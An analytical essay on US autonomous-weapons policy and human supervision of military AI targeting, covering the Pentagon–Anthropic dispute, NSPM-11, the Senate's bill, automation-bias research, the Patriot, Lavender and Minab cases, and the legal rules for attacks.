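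The argument that the operator did not choose the scattered tanks seems stronger unless something connects each tank to the original formation. If a reconnaissance drone tracked the tanks as they scattered and sent their positions to the swarm, the swarm would still be attacking what the operator chose. If the radio link still works, the operator could select the tanks again on the screen. Without tracking or a new selection, the software is choosing targets and the swarm is an autonomous weapon.

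The brigade could still let the drones find and attack tanks on their own if the Pentagon had approved them for that use in those conditions. The directive forbids commanders to use them this way if they are approved only as semi-autonomous weapons. A revised directive could remove most of the doubt by making a target selection expire when the group breaks up or after a set time without a new sighting.

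### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic

In a January 2026 memo on making the US military an "AI-first" force, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, so that suppliers couldn't add restrictions of their own. Those terms would cover autonomous weapons that have passed the review, because American policy allows them.

Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that current models weren't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though he didn't argue that such weapons were always wrong. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier shouldn't decide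 which lawful operations the military could carry out.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who could later allow uses that neither said it wanted. Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon would have needed the company's agreement, while under "any lawful use" it could change its own policy, an internal document that Congress doesn't have to approve.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. The United States attacked Iran the next day. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, so the military was evidently still relying on it.

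Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under another law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned how the government may treat a supplier. They left the Pentagon and Congress to decide how much autonomy a weapon may have.

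### The June memorandum

Trump sided with the Pentagon on suppliers in NSPM-11, a White House memorandum he signed on 5 June. It requires national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as part of a wider effort to speed up AI adoption and undo the Biden administration's restrictions.

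The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. It did not say whether to keep the standard of human judgment or the senior review. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". Nobody could monitor or correct an attack drone without a radio during its flight, so it would meet this definition only if correcting its software between flights is enough. The wording allows Hegseth to interpret the requirement either way.

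The memorandum also says that AI use must respect the Constitution and civil liberties, and that commanders remain accountable for this. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, calls that language "lip service". The criticism is fair insofar as the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

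The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may be late, or may have finished a version it hasn't released. The memorandum separately ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public.

Reports of a change in the military's internal targeting doctrine appeared later in June. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Western news report, says that people initiate actions under current rules. The revised doctrine reportedly describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, and warns that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress may force the United States to use fully autonomous systems. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs said the revision followed years of study.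 Sputnik has an interest in making American policy look reckless, and its account of the unpublished document is second-hand. Even if accurate, the account describes a possible future change and does not establish that AI may start attacks now.

### The Senate's bill

The defense secretary can replace the directive by signing a new one, so some senators want its main rules in law. The Senate Armed Services Committee put them in its draft of the annual defense policy act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

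The draft would write the senior review into law and require "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also goes some way towards explaining what that means. A system would have to:

- let human operators supervise it and stop it;
- have a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- send its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

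These requirements could be much stricter than the directive, which allows a weapon to operate without supervision if the three officials approve it. A drone that attacks after jamming has cut its link can't send monitoring data or receive an order to stop. If the Senate means that supervision must be possible throughout an attack, the bill would rule out the drones that the Pentagon hopes to test in later rounds of Drone Dominance. If supervision must be possible only while the link works, the bill would change much less. The second reading fits better with the rest of the draft, which urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

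The bill would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. According to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, Senate bill S. 4784 would make the head of a proposed robotics command the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems. That officer would know what the troops need, but would also be judging weapons that the command would be set up to promote.

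The House Armed Services Committee drafted its own section on updating the policy for autonomous systems and a programme for reporting AI incidents. The Senate draft also provides for the robotics command. Congress had apparently not passed a final act by early December.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Both the directive and the Senate's draft depend on what counts as a weapon system. CSIS proposed in *Defining Autonomy* that the term should include command software that selects targets, even when it runs far from any drone. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and relies on the Pentagon's dictionary for the definition, which includes the equipment and people that a weapon needs to work. A lawyer could plausibly argue that this definition already covers targeting software, or that such software is only an intelligence tool.

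CSIS's proposal would close a gap that might let developers avoid the senior review by moving a drone's recognition model to a server. A software error on the server could also do more damage than one on a single drone, because it might send fifty drones to the wrong place.

It is hard to decide which software should count as a weapon. A program like Delta marks vehicles on a map, ranks video feeds and helps soldiers choose what to attack. If all such software counted, the Pentagon would have to run weapons tests on a large part of its office software, and the three officials would have little time for armed drones. Just Security raises a similar problem with AI "agents" that plan operations and recommend courses of action, which don't clearly fit any of the Pentagon's three classes.

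A narrower version of CSIS's rule would work better. Software would count as part of an autonomous weapon if its output could lead to an attack without a person identifying the particular target. This would include a program that sends drones to whatever it detects, but not a map that a commander consults.

Even this would miss some serious errors. Early in the Iran war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. If a person approved that target, the narrower rule would not have applied. Software that only recommends targets therefore needs its own tests, including checks on how old its data is.

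### Faster approval or more safeguards

The case for faster approval is that drones and countermeasures change in weeks, while an autonomous weapon needs two rounds of signatures from some of the Pentagon's busiest officials. A new paint scheme or decoy can make recognition software useless before the second round. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated in six months and must account for what adversaries are doing. Delay can also get soldiers killed doing dangerous jobs that a drone could have done.

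But nobody has publicly identified a useful weapon that the review delayed. Semi-autonomous drones don't need the review, the deputy secretary can waive it, and no one used the review in its first decade. Programme managers may have avoided autonomy to escape the paperwork, which would be a real drawback, but there is little public evidence of this either.

Senator Ruben Gallego argued for caution in a letter to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11, warning that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host US bases (Gallego, 2026). Such a country might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could try to exploit this by tricking a hastily tested drone into attacking the wrong people. These military reasons for caution would hold even for someone with no moral objection to autonomous weapons.

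Horowitz is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, and he sees the revision as a chance for Congress to require human judgment by law. Commanders have strong reasons to reject a drone that might attack their own soldiers, but weaker reasons to notice mistakes that harm other people, especially where nobody investigates the strike.

Small error rates matter more when armies use drones in bulk. If drones attack the wrong thing once in every 1,000 attacks, 200,000 attacks would include about 200 such mistakes. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error, because *n* error-free trials can only show that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If each trial used up a $5,000 drone, the tests would cost $15 million, or about 1.4 per cent of Drone Dominance's budget. The programme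 could afford that for a new model, but repeating the tests after every nightly update would cost nearly $5.5 billion a year.

The Pentagon could save time without dropping the review. Senior officials could approve a drone for certain targets, places and error rates, and developers could then update its software within those limits after automated tests on recorded video. The directive already comes close to this, because it requires a new approval only when a change takes the weapon substantially outside what officials approved before. More testers and a larger library of test footage would speed up approvals, so cutting the testing office's budget seems likely to cause the delays that the administration complains about.

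### What other countries require

Other governments use similar phrases, but few have published anything as specific as the American rules.

| Country or alliance | What its public position asks for | Must a person choose each target? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment, testing and senior review | No |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement that suits the context | No general rule |
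| NATO | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | No |
| Ukraine | No legal definition of an autonomous drone | No known rule, though crews usually do |
| Russia | Human control in a form that each state decides for itself | No known rule |
| China | A ban on a narrow class of weapons that people can't stop | No known rule for other weapons |
| Israel | Human judgment under existing law | No known rule |

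British policy sounds stricter than American policy but probably leaves commanders about as much discretion in practice. Britain's defence ministry speaks of "meaningful human control", which it says comes "through context-appropriate human involvement", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site. That qualifier is similar to the American term "appropriate", and the ministry's detailed AI rules, from November 2024, call for "appropriate human oversight".

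NATO's principle is even closer to American policy. Its phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care" repeats the wording of an AI principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and that Directive 3000.09 includes. NATO's principle concerns how people behave when they develop and use AI. It sets no requirements for what a weapon must be able to do, and NATO leaves weapons approval to its members.

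In Ukraine, commanders and manufacturers set most of the limits. SkyFall, for example, chose to keep a pilot approval step in its interceptors. A Ukrainian company could remove that step much faster than an American one could get through the senior review. This speed helps Ukraine adapt but leaves less of a record of who decided the software was ready.

Russia's position would permit a V2U drone that selects its own targets, if Russia regards the planning before launch as sufficient control. China supports a ban, but only on weapons that meet several conditions at once, including that nobody can stop the weapon after launch and that it can learn and expand its abilities by itself. Few if any of today's drones would meet all the conditions. A swarm that hunts scattered tanks would fall outside the ban if its operator could recall it.

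Israel has published no counterpart to US Directive 3000.09, but for more than thirty years it has built weapons that select their own targets. The Harpy selects a radar to attack without an operator's approval, so Israeli policy evidently allows human judgment to be limited to the area and type of target in at least some cases. Nothing Israel has published makes clear whether the policy allows the same for attacks on vehicles or people.

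## Whether human supervision works in practice

Requiring a person to approve every attack achieves little if that person can't tell a good target from a bad one. To make a real decision, an operator needs information, time, competence and the power to refuse. Suppose software draws a box around a truck on the operator's screen and labels it military. The label alone gives the operator no reason to doubt it, so some of the information has to come from elsewhere, such as whether aid convoys use that road. Checking takes time, and the operator must know when the software tends to fail. Refusing requires a working radio link and a commander who won't punish the operator for a missed target.

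### Automation bias

A human supervisor may simply accept the machine's answer. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define automation bias in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook something because the software didn't point it out. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

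Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI lies in how people use it, not in the technology. This claim is plausible for drones that wait for a pilot's approval, but not for a V2U drone without a radio, because nobody can supervise it after launch.

In an experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

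Identifying aircraft is closer to choosing targets. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI trusted it slightly too little. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to the software, like the one Ukrainian drone crews get, could make them worse supervisors than no introduction.

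A later experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wing and tail shape, then received a sometimes incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training can reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the military. Cadets also differ from the public in age and education, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference between the groups was due to training. Participants also answered before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of targets usually sees the machine's answer first.

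The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Military reviewers fall somewhere between these two groups. They are trained and the stakes are high, but a long list of targets may push them to hurry, like the online workers.

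Supervision could be worthwhile despite some bias if people and software together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to lower performance. This is a problem for anyone who treats human approval as a safeguard in itself. However, a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the worst mistakes, because the average counts a missed truck and a bombed hospital as one error each.

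### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, wasn't working. Britain's inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and no link to their headquarters. It also found that the software's criteria were too broad, because they covered radar-homing missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have.

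On 2 April another battery's software falsely detected a ballistic missile, and the battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that the crew had been told only to ready their launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

Nobody seriously disputes that the software misclassified both aircraft, but how far automation bias contributed is less clear. A 2005 US Defense Science Board report found that Patriot crews worked largely automatically and had learned to trust the software. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no information that contradicted the software's classification, so many people without that bias would probably have fired too. Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot shootdowns with Navy air-defence incidents and attribute over-reliance to an organisation's training and procedures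 as well as to individual judgment.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that helped intelligence officers identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly checking that the person was a man, although they knew the software was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

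According to The Cove, the Israeli military acknowledges that Lavender exists but calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military called the reported figures "baseless in fact" and said its systems help analysts rather than replace them. The review time, error rate and number of names are detailed allegations from several insiders, but nobody outside the military has been able to check them against its records.

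If the figures are right, 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one officer 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for 100 officers. A pace of 20 seconds would therefore have been largely a choice about staff and urgency rather than an unavoidable result of using the software.

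The Cove argues that an army needs a written procedure for reviewing targets whether its officers spend 20 seconds or 200 on each one. That is true, but the time still matters, because 20 seconds is barely enough to read the file, while in 200 an officer might discover that a phone had changed hands.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and proposes targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can choose an aircraft or weapon, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran that *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) counted. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior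 officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The Pentagon stresses that people decide on every strike.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 182. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the deaths "correlated" with an American attack. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that within a week the military's own assessment pointed to an American strike.

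The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016, and that it had gained public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it military in its target data. The satellite evidence is strong because anyone can compare the old and new images.

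Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials. An analyst reportedly noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a program not connected to the main targeting database, according to a letter from 25 senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). People reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. The targeting software also warned that some of its intelligence was old, and commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

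The role of AI is the most disputed part of the Minab school strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials blamed outdated data that people had entered. Both accounts could be true, since software can recommend a building because a person mislabelled it years earlier. Nothing published so far suggests that image recognition mistook the school for a military building.

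Bloomberg also found that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't, as summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). If so, they were relying on a check the software wasn't making. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

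Maven's object recognition is a separate weakness. According to Military Times, in 2024 it identified tanks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. An analyst who accepted all its answers would therefore have done worse than one working without it. The software has probably improved since then, but better recognition wouldn't have corrected the label on the school.

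### Unaided people make these mistakes too

Defenders of military AI reply that people misidentify targets too, especially under stress. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed crew members, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The ship's advanced computer system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported it descending towards them.

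Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recounts letting his US Army Rangers fire on the wrong place in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all seemed to confirm the enemy's position. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that could flag contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he opposes letting software make the decision because it can't judge intent in close combat as people can.

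The reply is a good argument against treating human judgment as the gold standard, but it supports using software to check people more than it supports removing them, since people and software often make different mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same error faster. A fair comparison of error rates would require testing people alone, software alone and the two together on similar targets. No armed force appears to have published such a comparison for real strikes.

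### How much time a reviewer has

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One commander approving every strike without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. The average time available for each decision is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of proposals, including those they reject.

| Staff, each working 8 hours | Time for each of 1,000 proposals | Time for each of 2,000 proposals, if half are rejected |
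|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 4.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 100 | 48 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 250 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

The first two rows match the size of Central Command's civilian-harm team. The Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Other officers also reviewed targets, but the Pentagon hasn't said how many. Erfan writes that nobody responsible for reducing civilian harm examined the Minab site before the strike.

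These figures don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because planners can prepare a list before a war begins. Over four weeks of working days, ten people could have spent 96 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets. The order for such a large assault reportedly came only in the last days of February, but the senators point out that the administration had been planning for weeks. The school was a fixed building that had been in the database for years. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker excuse for the officers who approved the Minab strike than for the Patriot crew.

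Operators of drones that search for moving targets must decide quickly, and the number of drones per operator matters a great deal. Suppose each drone raises an alert every ten minutes on average, at random times, and a proper check takes 90 seconds. The average wait before the operator can start a check is *uS*/[2(1 − *u*)], where *u* is the share of the operator's time spent on checks and *S* the length of each check.

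| Drones per operator | Share of time spent on checks | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8 seconds |
| 3 | 45% | 37 seconds |
| 5 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 6 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 7 | 105% | Keeps growing |

The wait becomes a problem well before the operator runs out of time. With five drones, a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves more than 2 km, on average, before the operator looks at it. The unit could add operators or shorten the checks. If each check took 20 seconds, one person could handle 20 drones with an average wait of 20 seconds. A human would still formally approve every attack, and the unit would appear four times as efficient as with five drones. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that AI targeting already leaves operators so little time for review that mistakes will follow.

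### Remedies

No single remedy would have prevented both the Tornado shootdown and the Minab strike, because they had different causes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had too little time and information. In the Minab case, information about the school existed, but either it didn't reach the people who approved the target or they approved it anyway.

| Remedy | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
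|---|---|---|
| Narrower target types | Probably would have helped | Little use, since the data listed the school as military |
| Limits on area and duration | Might have helped if they had protected aircraft routes | Little use against a fixed building |
| More reviewers per target | Little use with a minute to decide | Useful if they had looked at new images |
| Blocking targets with old data | No use | Probably would have prevented the strike |
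| Logs and reviews | Could have helped prevent the later F/A-18 shootdown | Could have exposed similar errors before the war |

Limits on area, duration and target type reduce what a supervisor has to check and leave less time for the situation to change. A drone that may attack only radars for ten minutes in an empty valley needs less supervision than one that searches a town for trucks all afternoon. Limits also work when jamming cuts the link and the operator can no longer intervene. The evidence for these limits comes mainly from accidents and simple arithmetic rather than controlled trials. The British inquiry's criticism of the Patriot's broad criteria is probably the best real example.

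There is better experimental evidence that interface design can reduce over-reliance on AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. The participants weren't soldiers, and a design that adds ten seconds may be unusable against an incoming missile, though the delay would matter very little when the target is a building on a list.

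The reported warnings before Minab show the limits of a message that users can dismiss. A stronger design would block the release of any target whose intelligence was more than, say, a year old until someone attached a recent image. Völkerrechtsblog notes that officers were already expected to check outdated target data against newer intelligence, so the software would only enforce an existing duty.

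After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), Maven can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still can't correct the main intelligence database by itself. The Pentagon has published no results from these changes. Better warnings should catch some errors, but they may also make reviewers more confident about targets that raise no warning, as happened to the students in the flight simulator when their aid gave no alert.

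Testers could measure how many mistakes human reviewers catch by putting known errors into a list of proposed targets during an exercise. Airports already test their staff in a similar way, by adding pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images. Testing the software alone can't show whether a tired officer will overrule it. The results would apply only to similar workloads, so an officer who catches 90 per cent of mistakes at five targets an hour would need another test at forty.

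A second reviewer helps only if they can catch mistakes the first one misses. Suppose 100 proposals are wrong and each reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors they see. After the first review, 40 errors remain, and a second reviewer working independently would reduce that to 16. If both consult the same outdated database, the second may find none of the remaining 40. The Cove proposes a second reviewer for AI-recommended strikes above a certain risk to civilians. That would be worth the delay if the second reviewer also had to use a source that the software hadn't used.

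Logs and reviews after a strike can reveal a pattern of errors before the next one, though too late for the people already killed. Lewis considers such checks more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision, because without them nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* goes further, calling for a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A commander would find it hard to accept a pause in all AI-assisted strikes during a war. A pause only for targets with the same fault, such as former military buildings with old data, would be much easier to accept and would address the known danger directly.

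Cohen reports that, as of early July, the US military had not ordered a detailed intelligence study of the Minab strike, though such a study usually follows a notable strike. An American official said a separate investigation had replaced it, but the Pentagon has not published that investigation. Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what those involved had told investigators, while its commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

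## The legal and moral arguments over autonomous weapons

A supervisor can't stop a drone that has lost its communications link, but that alone doesn't make the drone illegal. Apart from its rules on mines, international humanitarian law has no rules written specifically for autonomous weapons. Its general rules cover attacks with any weapon, and governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether those rules are enough.

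### The rules for any attack

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a farmer's truck qualifies only while it is put to military use, such as carrying soldiers to the front. Attackers must also spare anyone who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness.

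The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The law has no formula for this comparison. Attackers are judged on what they could foresee, including indirect harm such as a hospital losing power.

Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers have to do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce harm, give a warning if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it proves unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. Queguiner explains that the drafters chose flexible wording because mistakes in war are inevitable, but that the rules still set clear standards of conduct.

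Because all these duties fall on people, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must judge in advance the legality of every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. But if it began only when the software picked a target, nobody would be there to make that judgment.

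### A drone near a civilian road

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to search six square kilometres for an hour and destroy the first armoured vehicle it recognises. Scouts saw enemy armour in the area that morning, but civilians use a road that runs through it.

The commander can settle a good deal before launch, but some of the answers may change during the hour.

| Question | What the commander can judge before launch | What could change the answer |
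|---|---|---|
| Is the target military? | Armoured vehicles nearly always are | The drone finds an armoured ambulance, or a crew that is surrendering |
| Will the software recognise it correctly? | Test results for local vehicles and the day's weather | Smoke, or a vehicle missing from the tests |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | The size of the warhead and the usual traffic | A bus stops beside the vehicle |
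| Is the vehicle worth destroying? | Its place in the enemy's plans | A ceasefire, or friendly troops capture it |
| Can someone call off the attack? | Whether the drone has a working link | Jamming |

A sound judgment about the risk to civilians can quickly go out of date when traffic changes. Suppose the armoured vehicle is standing beside a road and the explosion endangers anyone within 50 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about seven seconds to pass through the danger area. If 60 cars pass each hour at random times, the chance that at least one is in danger when the drone strikes is about 11 per cent. If people start fleeing a nearby town and traffic rises to 600 cars an hour, the chance is about 70 per cent. The commander has to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes, including civilians fleeing a battle.

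The risk of misidentifying targets could make an autonomous weapon's attack unlawful even when few civilians are nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross says an attack is indiscriminate if, for example, the weapon is set to detect a type of troop carrier in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It doesn't say how likely a mistake must be for the attack to count as indiscriminate.

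The commander could keep the search area 200 m from the road, cut the search from an hour to ten minutes, or wait until a curfew empties the road. If a piloted drone could do the job with less risk to civilians, the rule on precautions may require the commander to use it. Jamming might make a piloted drone impractical, but that wouldn't make an indiscriminate attack lawful.

The assessment is harder if the commander launches twenty drones. In the ICRC's view, the commander must weigh each strike separately unless the strikes serve a single objective, such as disabling a network of air-defence radars. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole. This approach could make it easier to justify hitting a minor vehicle near the road, though even a combined attack must have a definite beginning and end.

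### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). This legal review is separate from testing and from the senior officials' approval under Directive 3000.09, though all three use much of the same evidence.

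Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. They might approve the armoured-vehicle drone for open desert, but a commander could still break the law by launching it beside a busy road. They must reject a weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. The ICRC thinks this rule would probably exclude weapons that go on learning after launch, because users couldn't predict what the weapons would attack. Most recognition models on today's drones stay fixed after launch, and developers retrain them between flights.

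Retraining also complicates legal review. States should review a weapon again if a change affects how it selects or engages targets, but Wood and Hamilton point out that even a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside arms companies so that reviews run alongside development. This would probably catch some faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But companies could reject the advice, so someone independent would still have to check the weapons soldiers receive.

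### Whether software can follow the law

A weapon can pass its legal review and still be wrong to use. Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, reduces the debate to whether autonomous weapons would work better or worse than others and whether autonomy is a moral problem in itself. Better engineering could answer objections about performance, but not objections to autonomy itself.

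The most common objection is that a weapon that picks its own targets will sometimes attack people the law protects, because lawful targeting depends on context and software judges by appearance. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that such weapons would miss the subtle clues that reveal what people intend.

The ICRC's examples are persuasive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft. The two thefts could look identical on video. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. Sparrow (2016) adds in *Robots and respect* that men in some countries carry rifles as a matter of honour, and that old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb on.

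Yet the best reply comes from Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who wants a ban, who points out that software doesn't need to understand the law if people use it only where the legal questions are simple. Submarines rarely carry civilians, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. He rejects the claim that a weapon could never tell military from civilian objects in such settings. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

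The reply is weaker where people might surrender. Sparrow considers electronic "surrender beacons", which might be practical for vehicles but wouldn't protect an unconscious soldier who had never switched one on. The objection therefore justifies keeping autonomous weapons away from towns and individual soldiers, at least with current technology, but it gives little reason to ban a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships.

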